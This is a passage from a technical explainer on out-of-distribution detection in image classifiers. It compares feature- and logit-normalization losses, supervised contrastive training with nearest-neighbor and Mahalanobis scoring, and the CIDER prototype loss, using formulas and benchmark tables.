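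The normalized networks had also collapsed much further, with an NC1 of 0.17 after 60 epochs, compared with 2.69 without normalization. Normalization may therefore improve detection by speeding up collapse. To test whether collapse itself helps, the researchers took fifteen ordinary networks at epoch 50 and replaced cross-entropy with a loss made up of the collapse measures. Within two epochs, AUROC on house numbers rose by 3.8 points, compared with 0.8 for networks that continued with cross-entropy. But after about five epochs, nearly all of the collapsed networks had fallen below their peak.

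Results from ordinary training were also mixed. Over the full 350 epochs, AUROC rose as the class means approached equal angles, with a correlation of magnitude 0.89. But both measures improve with training anyway, and the correlation disappeared between epochs 150 and 350. Some collapse seems to help a network that has little of it, but the degree of collapse does not predict how well a trained network will detect novel images.

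### Information in the length

The 2024 paper explains the benefit differently. A network that reaches the minimum of ordinary cross-entropy gives all features the same length, so length cannot show how familiar an image is. Normalization gives the classification layer vectors of equal length, so the raw lengths can vary. Haas and colleagues saw the variation in length shrink during ordinary training and grow during training with normalization. They used the raw length as the novelty score, with longer features indicating more familiar images.

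With this score, ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs with normalization reached an AUROC of 97.4% on house numbers and 88.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.8% and 81.0% after 350 epochs without it. When both networks trained for 60 epochs, normalization raised the AUROC on house numbers from 65.6% to 97.4% and accuracy from 89.8% to 92.6%.

The improvements look larger than they are because length is a poor score for an ordinary network. The Gaussian density score in the 2022 paper had already reached 91.5% and 87.5% on nearly identical networks trained without normalization. Against those figures, the gain is about six points on house numbers and one on CIFAR-100.

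The method also did worse on a harder training set. When Haas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet for 60 epochs, normalization raised AUROC on house numbers from 65.7% to 85.4%. But accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%, and AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 63.5% to 62.0%. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, with smaller losses. Both networks were weak classifiers even without normalization, so longer training might have changed the result. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 for 150 epochs, normalization raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 77.1% without reducing accuracy.

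The two explanations are compatible if feature directions collapse while lengths still vary, even though one explanation relies on collapse and the other on information that collapse would remove. The density score in the 2022 paper uses normalized features, so it depends only on their directions, and normalization during training makes these gather around their class means sooner. The 2024 score uses only the lengths. The features of two dog images can both lie close to the dog direction and still differ in length.

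It is less clear why length should measure familiarity. Haas and colleagues suggest that visual patterns shared by many training images receive more consistent weight updates, so images containing those patterns have longer features. Consistent with this, the network classified images with longer features more accurately. But that could also happen if short features simply marked difficult images, and they leave the cause to future work.

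### Keeping the length when scoring

T2FNorm, by Regmi and colleagues, normalizes features for training and for choosing the class, but computes the novelty score from the unnormalized feature divided by $T$. On CIFAR-10, the average feature length was 0.15 for novel images and 0.90 for familiar ones, compared with 5.43 and 6.16 under ordinary cross-entropy. The short features of novel images give nearly equal softmax probabilities, so the maximum softmax probability distinguishes them from familiar images much better.

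With ResNet-18, this score's average FPR95 fell from 53.4% for ordinary cross-entropy to 19.7%. When Regmi and colleagues also normalized the features for scoring, it rose to 48.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from keeping the features' length during scoring. Accuracy stayed about the same on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. According to the supplement to *T2FNorm*, dividing by norms other than L2 also beat ordinary cross-entropy, but L2 gave the best FPR95. These experiments all used small images, and the 2023 version of *T2FNorm* cautions that the results may not carry over to higher resolutions.

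LogitNorm, an earlier method, normalizes one step later. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, divide the whole vector of logits $\ell$ by its length:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\ell_y/(T\|\ell\|)}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/(T\|\ell\|)}}.$$

A low temperature matters here for the same reason as before. Wei and colleagues prove that with ten classes and $T=1$ the loss cannot fall below 0.80, and they use $T=0.04$ for CIFAR-10. They normalize only during training, so at test time the softmax score still depends on the length of the logits. In one example, an ordinary network gave both a familiar and a novel image a top probability of 1.0, while a LogitNorm network gave the familiar image 0.66 and the novel one 0.14. Average FPR95 fell from 49.5% to 15.7% across six novel datasets, none of which was a near-OOD dataset such as CIFAR-100.

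LogitNorm works less well with some other scores. Regmi and colleagues trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and used energy as the novelty score. The average FPR95 was 34.5% for ordinary cross-entropy, 55.3% for LogitNorm and 20.1% for T2FNorm. LogitNorm matched cross-entropy on ResNet-18, and most of its deficit came from the other two networks.

### Two kinds of feature collapse in LogitNorm

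Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trace LogitNorm's weaknesses to dimensional collapse, in which the training features vary along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. They consider this a loss of information. Neural collapse also leaves features varying along few directions, however, so this is not a fault in itself. Losing a direction matters for detection if it would have separated a novel class, such as foxes, from the known classes, such as dog breeds.

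In origin collapse, the features of novel images gather near the origin. Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with only two feature dimensions and plotted the features. The features of novel house-number images lay near the origin even after ordinary cross-entropy training. Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm strengthens this tendency. The length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the feature, so LogitNorm in effect scales each image's logits by its feature's distance from the origin.

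Whether origin collapse is harmful depends on the score. T2FNorm relies on it because short features give novel images low softmax probabilities. Being near the origin doesn't help a score that normalizes features, and it makes the feature's direction unstable, since a small shift can rotate a short vector by a large angle.

Their method, ELogitNorm, replaces LogitNorm's scaling factor with the feature's average distance to the decision boundaries. If $m$ is the predicted class, this distance is

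$$D(h) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\ne m}\frac{\left|(w_m-w_i)\cdot h + b_m - b_i\right|}{\|w_m-w_i\|},$$

and the loss is cross-entropy on the logits $\ell_c/D(h)$. Each term is the distance from $h$ to the plane on which the logits of classes $m$ and $i$ are equal. The method needs no temperature. Doubling all the weights and biases doubles the logits but leaves these distances unchanged, so the classification layer can set the scale itself.

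Ding and colleagues argue that ELogitNorm prevents collapse to the origin because its scaling factor is zero on a subspace, which has 503 dimensions for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whereas LogitNorm's is zero at a single point. This argument describes the loss and doesn't establish where a novel image's feature will land, so the experiments are better evidence. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the maximum softmax probability as the score.

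| Training set | Novel inputs | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 90.1 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | near | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
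| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | far | 85.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

Both methods improve far-OOD detection on every training set. They also clearly improve near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10. On the three training sets with more classes, LogitNorm is worse than cross-entropy at near-OOD detection, and ELogitNorm is slightly worse on two and slightly better on one. Neither method is likely to help much with near-OOD inputs unless the training set is as simple as CIFAR-10.

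ELogitNorm also improves scores that ignore length. With the nearest-neighbor score on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 90.6% to 92.6% for near-OOD inputs and from 93.0% to 96.6% for far-OOD inputs, so the loss must also have improved the directions of the features. On CIFAR-100, AUROC with the same score barely changed for either group.

LogitNorm reduced accuracy somewhat. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues measured 95.1% for cross-entropy, 94.3% for LogitNorm and 94.5% for ELogitNorm. After 200 epochs, ELogitNorm had caught up with cross-entropy.

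### Normalizing only at test time

Another option is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and normalize the features only when computing the novelty score. This requires no change to training and works with pretrained networks. The nearest-neighbor score of Sun and colleagues includes this normalization. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) adds it to the Mahalanobis score by normalizing all features before computing the class means and the shared covariance.

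The ordinary Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and poorly on others. Müller and Hein compared two strong ImageNet models on NINCO, a difficult collection of novel images. A vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%, while the more accurate SwinV2-B (87.1%) had an FPR95 of 58.2%.

They traced the difference to feature length. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, nearly all of them would have about the same length. SwinV2-B's feature lengths varied much more than that, both within classes and between them, so a covariance shared by all classes fits them poorly. Suppose the dogs' features have length 10, the cats' have length 20, and both deviate from their class direction by about 5 degrees. The dogs' features then deviate sideways by about 0.9 and the cats' by about 1.7, so a single covariance is too wide for the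 dogs and too narrow for the cats. After normalization, both deviate by about 0.09.

SwinV2-B's classes became more similar in spread after normalization. Müller and Hein's measure of how much each class's covariance differs from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12. For the transformer that had worked well from the start, it was 0.05 both before and after. Normalization consistently improved the Mahalanobis score across 44 ImageNet models.

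In SwinV2-B, images with short features received familiar scores whether or not they were familiar. Black or single-color images often produce short features, which helps explain why the Mahalanobis score can miss these obvious novelties. In T2FNorm, by contrast, short features mark an image as novel. Length is therefore worth keeping only if training has made it informative and the score treats short features as novel. For the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary network, plotting the lengths of the training features for each class is a quick way to check whether normalization is likely to help, which it is if the lengths vary widely.

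## Supervised contrastive training with nearest-neighbor scoring

Cross-entropy on normalized features still compares each image with one weight vector per class. The supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) has no class weights and instead compares each image with the others in its batch. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues proposed it in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) to improve classification accuracy, and novelty detection researchers adopted it within months. Both losses have the same ideal arrangement of features, a simplex, so any advantage of SupCon must come from how real networks behave before they reach it.

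### The loss, term by term

Let $u_i$ be the normalized vector that the network outputs for image $i$, and let $P(i)$ be the set of other images in the batch with the same label. The loss for image $i$, called the anchor, is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot u_p/T}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{u_i\cdot u_a/T}}.$$

The numerator grows with the cosine between the anchor and one positive $p$. The denominator sums the same quantity over every image in the batch except the anchor. The fraction is therefore the softmax probability of picking $p$ from these images, where images closer to the anchor are more likely to be picked. The loss averages the negative log of this probability over the anchor's positives, then sums the results over all anchors.

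Suppose a batch contains two dogs and two cats, whose vectors lie on a circle at the angles in the table. Dog 2 has a cosine of 0.766 with dog 1, 0.643 with cat 1 and 0.174 with cat 2. At $T=0.1$ the exponentials are 2,123, 619 and 5.7, so the probability assigned to dog 1 is 0.773 and dog 2's loss is $-\log 0.773 = 0.258$.

| Anchor | Position | Angle to nearest image of the other class | Loss at $T=0.1$ | Loss at $T=1$ |
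|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0° | 90° | 0.0005 | 0.56 |
| Dog 2 | 40° | 50° | 0.258 | 0.89 |
| Cat 1 | 90° | 50° | 0.102 | 0.80 |
| Cat 2 | 120° | 80° | 0.001 | 0.56 |

At the low temperature, nearly all of the loss comes from dog 2 and cat 1, which are neighbors across the class boundary. The gradient for dog 2 pulls it toward dog 1 with a weight of 0.227 and pushes it away from cat 1 with a weight of 0.225. The push away from cat 2 has a weight of only 0.002. Older contrastive methods needed a separate search to find such hard pairs. At $T=1$, the well-placed dog 1 contributes more than half as much to the loss as dog 2.

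With several positives per anchor, the loss can't reach zero, because the denominator for each positive also includes the others. If an anchor has three positives, their probabilities average at most 1/3, so the loss is at least $\log 3 = 1.10$. With 204 positives, the minimum is 5.3. Loss values from runs with different batch sizes are therefore not comparable.

### Averaging outside the logarithm

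Khosla and colleagues also tried moving the average over positives inside the logarithm, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. They attribute the drop to a less favorable gradient. This version is also worse for clustering, because the loss depends only on the total probability of all the positives. An anchor with one very close positive can have a loss near the minimum even if the rest of its class is far away, so the dog images could form two separate clusters. With the average outside, each positive has its own logarithm, so a single distant dog keeps the loss high.

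The difference matters for anyone reusing code. Two papers on novelty detection, *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) and *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021), print a formula with the sum over positives inside the logarithm.

### The training recipe

1. Alter each photograph in the batch twice at random, for example by cropping, flipping and changing colors. Four photographs become eight images, and each anchor then has three positives and four negatives.
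2. Pass every image through the encoder, an ordinary network without its classification layer. The result is the feature $h$, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50.
3. Pass the feature through a projection head, either a single linear layer or a small network with one hidden layer. Normalize its 128 outputs to get $u$, and compute the loss there.
4. Train with large batches for a long time. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used batches of 1,024 photographs, 500 epochs, a temperature of 0.1 and a learning rate that started at 0.5 and fell along a cosine curve.
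5. Discard the head, freeze the encoder, and train a linear classifier on its features with cross-entropy. Khosla and colleagues found that ten epochs can be enough.

Distance scoring doesn't require the fifth step, but classifying an accepted image normally does. The classifier can also be trained alongside the encoder, as long as its gradient doesn't flow into the encoder.

Large batches help because all positives and negatives come from the current batch. Khosla and colleagues used 6,144 photographs per batch on ImageNet but considered 2,048 enough for most purposes. When they also stored 8,192 vectors from earlier batches to compare against, a batch size of 256 gave 79.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 78.7% from the large batches without stored vectors.

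Each photograph passes through the encoder twice per epoch, so 500 epochs of SupCon process as many images as 1,000 epochs of ordinary training on single views. Extra computation does not seem to explain SupCon's benefit for classification. Khosla and colleagues measured 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet for SupCon and 77.6% for their own cross-entropy network. Doubling the batch size for cross-entropy gave 77.5%, and training it for 1,400 epochs gave 77.0%. They did not run this check for novelty detection.

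### Which layer to score

The loss acts on the output of the projection head, but most detectors use the feature from the layer before the head. Sun and colleagues compared the two using the nearest-neighbor score on a SupCon network trained on ImageNet, and the earlier layer performed better on all four novel datasets. They suggest that the head discards information when it compresses 2,048 numbers to 128. SupCon also directly rewards collapse at the head's output, so the earlier layer can keep differences within a class, such as those between dogs, that the loss would penalize at the output.

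The features still need normalizing at test time. Without normalization, FPR95 on the same network was 61 points worse. Familiar images had longer feature vectors than novel ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when their directions are similar.

### Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors

SSD+, the version of Sehwag and colleagues' method that uses labels, combines SupCon with a Mahalanobis score. Sun and colleagues call their nearest-neighbor score KNN when the network is trained with cross-entropy and KNN+ when it is trained with SupCon. They also computed Mahalanobis scores on the same networks. The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over five novel datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

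| Training | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy, 100 epochs | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SupCon, 500 epochs | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 87.4 | 54.7 |
| ImageNet, SupCon, 700 epochs | 63.2 | 38.5 |

Changing the training matters more than changing the score on CIFAR-10, but less on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor Mahalanobis results on ImageNet to its larger number of classes and more complex data, which make it less plausible that every class is Gaussian. With SupCon on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had a lower FPR95 than nearest neighbors on house numbers (1.5% against 2.4%) but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (45.5% against 38.8%).

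SSD+, as Sehwag and colleagues designed it, is simpler than a Mahalanobis score with one mean per class. Although the features of familiar images form ten clusters, SSD+ treats them as one, with a single mean and covariance matrix, because adding clusters made detection worse in the last block of the network. If the class means form an ideal simplex and the features spread little around them, the means vary equally in all nine directions they span, so every unit vector in that span gets the same score. A fox whose features fell midway between those of dogs and cats would score as familiar as a dog. The score detects novel images only if their features leave the span of the class means, which the good results of SSD+ suggest they often do.

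*SupEuclid* (Haas, 2023) drops the covariance and uses the plain Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. Fifteen ResNet-18 networks, trained with SupCon on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, had an average AUROC of 99.6% on house numbers and 92.1% on CIFAR-100. Their average FPR95 was 2.2% and 31.5%, compared with 2.4% and 38.8% for KNN+. These figures come from separate training runs, so they don't prove that class means are better than neighbors, but they make it doubtful that CIFAR-10 needs a more elaborate score. If the clusters are round and equally tight, the distance to the mean and the distance to the 50th neighbor rank images in nearly the same order.

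Sehwag and colleagues argued against Euclidean distance because it gives the most weight to the directions in which familiar features vary most, and those directions separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 least well. They tested networks trained without labels and measured distance from a single overall mean. Much of the variation around that mean can come from differences between classes, which Haas removes by measuring from the nearest class mean.

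### The number of neighbors and the cost of storing them

The nearest-neighbor distance is an estimate of density. If $n$ is the number of stored features, $m$ their dimension and $r_k$ the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th neighbor, the density of familiar features near $z$ is about

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A threshold on distance is therefore a threshold on density. Sun and colleagues prove that this gives the same decisions as the optimal rule applied to the estimated densities, provided that novel features are equally likely to land anywhere outside the dense familiar regions. A fox that lands among the dogs breaks that assumption.

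A small $k$ makes the score depend on individual training images. With $k=1$, one mislabeled fox among the training dogs could make every similar fox look familiar. A very large $k$ brings in neighbors from other clusters. From ten values between 1 and 5,000, Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 value is 1% of a class and the CIFAR-100 value is 40%, so these choices don't give a fixed proportion to use on other datasets. Averaging the distances to the first $k$ neighbors worked about as well as using only the $k$-th distance.

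The CIFAR-10 features need little storage. At four bytes per number, 50,000 features with 512 entries each take about 100 megabytes, compared with about one megabyte for the class means and covariance matrix. With ResNet-50, the features of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take about 10.5 gigabytes. Keeping a random 1% of them reduced this to about 105 megabytes and raised the average FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The best $k$ fell from 1,000 to 10, as the density formula predicts when $k$ and $n$ shrink together.

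The search also adds little time. With all features stored, scoring an ImageNet photograph took 10.5 milliseconds in total, compared with 7.0 for the softmax score and 28.3 for SSD+. With 1% of the features stored, it was as fast as the softmax score.

### Contrasting individual photographs

Before SSD+, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues had used contrastive training for detection in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020). According to Sehwag and colleagues, they kept cross-entropy and added an unlabeled contrastive loss:

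$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha L_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

They scored images with a Mahalanobis distance. The weight $\alpha$ must be tuned, and Sehwag and colleagues note that such methods choose the value that gives the best detection performance. SupCon doesn't need this weight because it uses the labels in the contrastive loss.

*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) gives a reason to expect contrastive losses to help. Cross-entropy gives a network no incentive to learn more than it needs to separate the classes, whereas contrastive learning teaches it to tell similar images from others. This argument fits the unlabeled loss of Winkens and colleagues better than it fits SupCon, because the unlabeled loss treats two different dogs as negatives, while SupCon rewards the network for ignoring their differences.

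Despite this, labels helped in the experiments of Sehwag and colleagues, where the tighter classes more than made up for any information SupCon discarded about individual images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the novel one, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 90.6% without labels to 93.4% with SupCon. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 69.6% to 72.1%.

SupCon's lower temperature may not suit the unlabeled loss. Sehwag and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without labels and got an AUROC on CIFAR-100 of 89.5% at a temperature of 0.5, 85.5% at 0.1, and 71.6% at 0.01. They argue that a low temperature saturates the loss before the network learns good features.

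### Augmentation and rotated negatives

In contrastive training, the random alterations determine which differences the network learns to ignore. If a rotated dog is a positive for the upright dog, the network learns to ignore rotation. CSI (contrasting shifted instances) instead treats strongly altered copies as negatives. Tack and colleagues rotate each photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The labeled version treats each combination of class and rotation as a separate class, which gives 40 classes for CIFAR-10. Two upright dogs are therefore positives, while an upright and a sideways dog are negatives. The rotated photographs are meant to stand in for novel inputs, so that the network learns to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

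Tack and colleagues trained networks without labels on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and used the other nine as novel inputs. Ordinary contrastive training had an average AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as positives lowered this to 76.5%, while treating them as negatives and adding a small classifier that predicts the rotation raised it to 94.3%. Removing random crops from the ordinary training lowered the average from 87.9% to 55.7%. At least without labels, the choice of augmentations can matter more than most differences between losses.

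Rotation works poorly for photographs of textures, which look much the same when rotated. On these, CSI with rotation did worse than ordinary contrastive training, while CSI with added noise did better. Tack and colleagues suggest choosing an alteration that an ordinary contrastive network already detects as novel. Of the six they tested on CIFAR-10, rotation was the easiest to detect.

Before KNN+, unlabeled CSI also used a nearest-neighbor score. It multiplies the test image's cosine similarity to the closest training image by the length of the test image's vector, both taken from the projection head, and combines the results for all four rotations. The labeled version uses the maximum softmax probability. It can first average the logits over the rotations, which makes scoring four times slower.

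The table compares these methods after training on CIFAR-10, with AUROC in percent.

| Method | Network | Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winkens and colleagues | ResNet-50, four times wider | Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 92.9 |
| CSI, labeled | ResNet-18 | softmax, averaged over rotations | 97.9 | 92.2 |
| SSD+ | ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis, one cluster | 99.9 | 93.4 |
| SupEuclid | ResNet-18 | Euclidean, nearest class mean | 99.6 | 92.1 |

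Although the networks, training schedules and scoring functions all differ, the CIFAR-100 results are within 1.3 points of one another. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer one method over another, and SupEuclid is the simplest to run.

### Changing only the loss

The comparison of KNN and KNN+ on CIFAR-10 overstates what SupCon itself contributes. The SupCon network trained for five times as many epochs, with two views of each photograph, so it processed about ten times as many images. Longer training alone can improve detection, as it did for the cross-entropy networks of Haas, Yolland and Rabus.

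Sehwag and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training their cross-entropy baseline with the same amount of computation and also scoring it with Mahalanobis distance. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, SupCon raised the AUROC from 90.6% to 93.4% when the novel dataset was CIFAR-100, and from 99.6% to 99.9% when it was house numbers. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel dataset, the AUROC rose from about 55% to 72.1%. This last gain looks large because the Mahalanobis score was only slightly better than chance on the cross-entropy network. The plain softmax score of a cross-entropy network reached 78.0% on the same task. Their best SupCon result on this task, 78.3%, also used a softmax score, from a small classifier trained on the features.

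Tack and colleagues kept the softmax score fixed and changed the training. On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with SupCon raised the AUROC from 88.6% to 97.3% for house numbers and from 85.8% to 88.6% for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-30, a thirty-class subset of ImageNet, SupCon was worse than cross-entropy on five of eight novel datasets, and the averages were almost equal, at 90.2% and 90.1%. CSI, which adds rotated images as negatives, beat both on all eight without averaging over rotations, with an average of 93.6%.

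The broadest comparison comes from Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their own detector encloses each class in a set of cones, but they also tested many existing scores on pairs of networks that they describe as identical except for the loss. The table shows how the average FPR95 on five far-OOD datasets changed between networks trained with cross-entropy and those trained with SupCon. The ViM score combines the logits with the part of a feature that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

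| Training set and network | Softmax | Nearest neighbor | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.8 → 43.3 | 44.9 → 15.7 | 27.4 → 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 57.2 → 23.1 | 51.9 → 11.4 | 33.1 → 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 85.2 → 75.6 | 87.2 → 60.5 | 80.2 → 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 80.8 → 73.5 | 80.2 → 56.5 | 77.0 → 55.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 82.4 → 74.5 | 70.9 → 46.3 | 57.1 → 63.5 |

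SupCon helped in 14 of the 15 cases, and in all five networks it helped the nearest-neighbor score most, so the loss and the score need to be chosen together. On the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, nearest neighbors did slightly worse than softmax, but with SupCon they did much better. The one case where SupCon didn't help was ViM on ResNet-50, where ViM was the best score tested on the cross-entropy network. If each ResNet-50 uses its best score, the SupCon network still does better, with 36.1% for the cone detector against 57.1% for ViM on the cross-entropy network, although a real user could not use the test results to choose the best score.

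Some of SupCon's advantage in the table may come from poorly tuned cross-entropy training, since Vapsi and colleagues used identical settings for both losses. They trained with a learning rate of 0.5, which Sun and colleagues also used for SupCon, but Sun and colleagues started at 0.1 for cross-entropy. With the nearest-neighbor score on CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy ResNet-18 of Sun and colleagues had an average FPR95 of 29.2% after only 100 epochs, compared with 44.9% for the network of Vapsi and colleagues on nearly the same five novel datasets.

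Vapsi and colleagues also tested their SupCon networks on near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 78.1% with the softmax score, 74.3% with nearest neighbors and 70.1% with SSD+. The three scores ranked the same way with ResNet-18. Sehwag and colleagues also found that softmax beat the Mahalanobis score on this pair of datasets. When a training set has many similar classes, training the linear classifier is worthwhile even if the plan is to use a distance score, because the classifier's softmax score may detect near-OOD inputs better.

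## Prototype losses that tighten and spread classes: CIDER

SupCon spreads the classes only indirectly, by pushing individual images of different classes apart. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that this leaves the classes too close together for novelty detection. Their method, CIDER (compactness and dispersion regularized learning), gives each class one prototype. One loss pulls each image toward its class's prototype, and another pushes the prototypes apart.

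### From a density on the sphere to the compactness loss

CIDER's derivation starts from the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on the sphere of a round Gaussian. If $z$ is a unit vector in $d$ dimensions and $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, the density is

$$p(z \mid c) = Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_c\cdot z}.$$

The concentration $\kappa$ sets how tightly the features gather around the prototype, and at $\kappa=0$ they cover the sphere evenly. Their distribution is the same as that of a round Gaussian, with variance $\sigma^2$ and center $\mu_c$, restricted to the unit sphere. The Gaussian's density is proportional to $e^{-\|z-\mu_c\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. On the sphere the squared distance is $2-2\mu_c\cdot z$, so the density is proportional to $e^{\mu_c\cdot z/\sigma^2}$, with $\kappa=1/\sigma^2$.

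The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to 1. *MARVEL* (2026), a detection method for datasets with very unequal class sizes, gives it in full:

$$Z_d(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa^{\nu}}{(2\pi)^{\nu+1}\, I_{\nu}(\kappa)}, \qquad \nu = \frac{d}{2}-1,$$

where $I_\nu$ is a modified Bessel function. CIDER never has to compute it. If all classes are equally common and share one $\kappa$, Bayes' rule puts the same factor in the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels:

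$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{\mu_c\cdot z/T}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j\cdot z/T}}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

The compactness loss is the negative log of this probability for the correct class, averaged over the images:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_i\cdot\mu_j/T}}.$$

This is cross-entropy on normalized features with normalized weights and a scale of $1/T$, except that prototypes replace the weight vectors. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same density outside image classification.

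Trained CIDER features cluster much more tightly around their prototypes than the density implies. CIDER's default temperature of 0.1 corresponds to $\kappa=10$, which in 128 dimensions gives an almost uniform distribution, with a typical feature about 86 degrees from its prototype. Trained features lie about 21 degrees away, which would require a $\kappa$ of roughly 890. The mismatch arises because the loss maximizes the probability of the label given the feature, not of the feature given the label, so it does not constrain clusters to the width that $\kappa$ implies. Accordingly, the default novelty score uses nearest neighbors instead of the density.

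### The dispersion loss

The compactness loss already pushes each image away from the prototypes of other classes. CIDER adds a term that involves only the prototypes:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne i} e^{\mu_i\cdot\mu_j/T}\right).$$

The exponential gives close pairs the most weight. The log of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents, so the loss is at least the average cosine between prototypes divided by $T$. That average cannot fall below $-1/(C-1)$. Hence

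$$L_{\text{dis}} \ge -\frac{1}{(C-1)\,T},$$

and only the simplex reaches this bound. With 128 dimensions, a simplex is possible for up to 129 classes, enough for CIFAR-100.

The dispersion loss resembles Wang and Isola's uniformity loss, but it spreads out class prototypes instead of individual images, so two images of dogs can stay close together.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{dis}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{comp}},$$

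with a default weight $\lambda_c$ of 2. Ming and colleagues chose it so that the two terms start out at a similar size. If all features initially point in nearly the same direction, the dispersion loss is about $1/T=10$. The compactness loss is about $\log C$, or 4.6 for 100 classes, and doubling it gives 9.2.

### The training procedure

1. Take a batch of 512 photographs and alter each one twice at random, which gives 1,024 images.
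2. Pass the images through the encoder and a two-layer projection head, and normalize the 128 outputs to get $z$.
3. For each image, move the prototype of its class slightly toward $z$:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\mu_c+(1-\alpha)z}{\|\alpha\mu_c+(1-\alpha)z\|}.$$

4. Compute both losses with the updated prototypes.
5. Update the weights of the encoder and the head by gradient descent.

Ming and colleagues train for 500 epochs at a temperature of 0.1, with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that starts at 0.5 and follows a cosine schedule. For CIFAR-10, they use ResNet-18 and score with the 100th nearest neighbor; for CIFAR-100, they use ResNet-34 and the 300th. Values of $\lambda_c$ between 0.5 and 2 worked about equally well, while an initial learning rate of 0.1 made detection worse.

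The third step is easy to get wrong when reimplementing the method. The dispersion loss contains only prototypes, which gradient descent does not train directly, so its gradient reaches the network only through the features just added to the moving average. If the code treats the updated prototypes as constants, the dispersion loss still appears in the logs but has no effect on training.

The factor $\alpha$ also controls how much of a prototype responds to this gradient. A CIFAR-10 batch contains about 100 images per class. At the default $\alpha=0.95$, the old prototype keeps a weight of about $0.95^{100}$, less than 1%, so the current batch determines nearly all of the new one. A CIFAR-100 batch has only about ten images per class, so the old prototype keeps a weight of about 60%. This may be why CIFAR-100 worked best with $\alpha=0.5$, which reduces that weight to about 0.1%. The lower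 $\alpha$ also makes the prototype noisier, because the latest image alone contributes about half of it.

The prototypes can also be trained by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, updating them with a moving average instead gave an average FPR95 about five points lower over three runs, and the results varied less.

### One step with three prototypes

Suppose the features lie on a circle, with the dog prototype at 0 degrees, the cat prototype at 120 and the truck prototype at 240. A dog image arrives at 20 degrees. With $\alpha=0.95$, the update moves the dog prototype about 1 degree toward it, which is small enough to ignore below. (With $\alpha=0.5$ it would move 10 degrees.)

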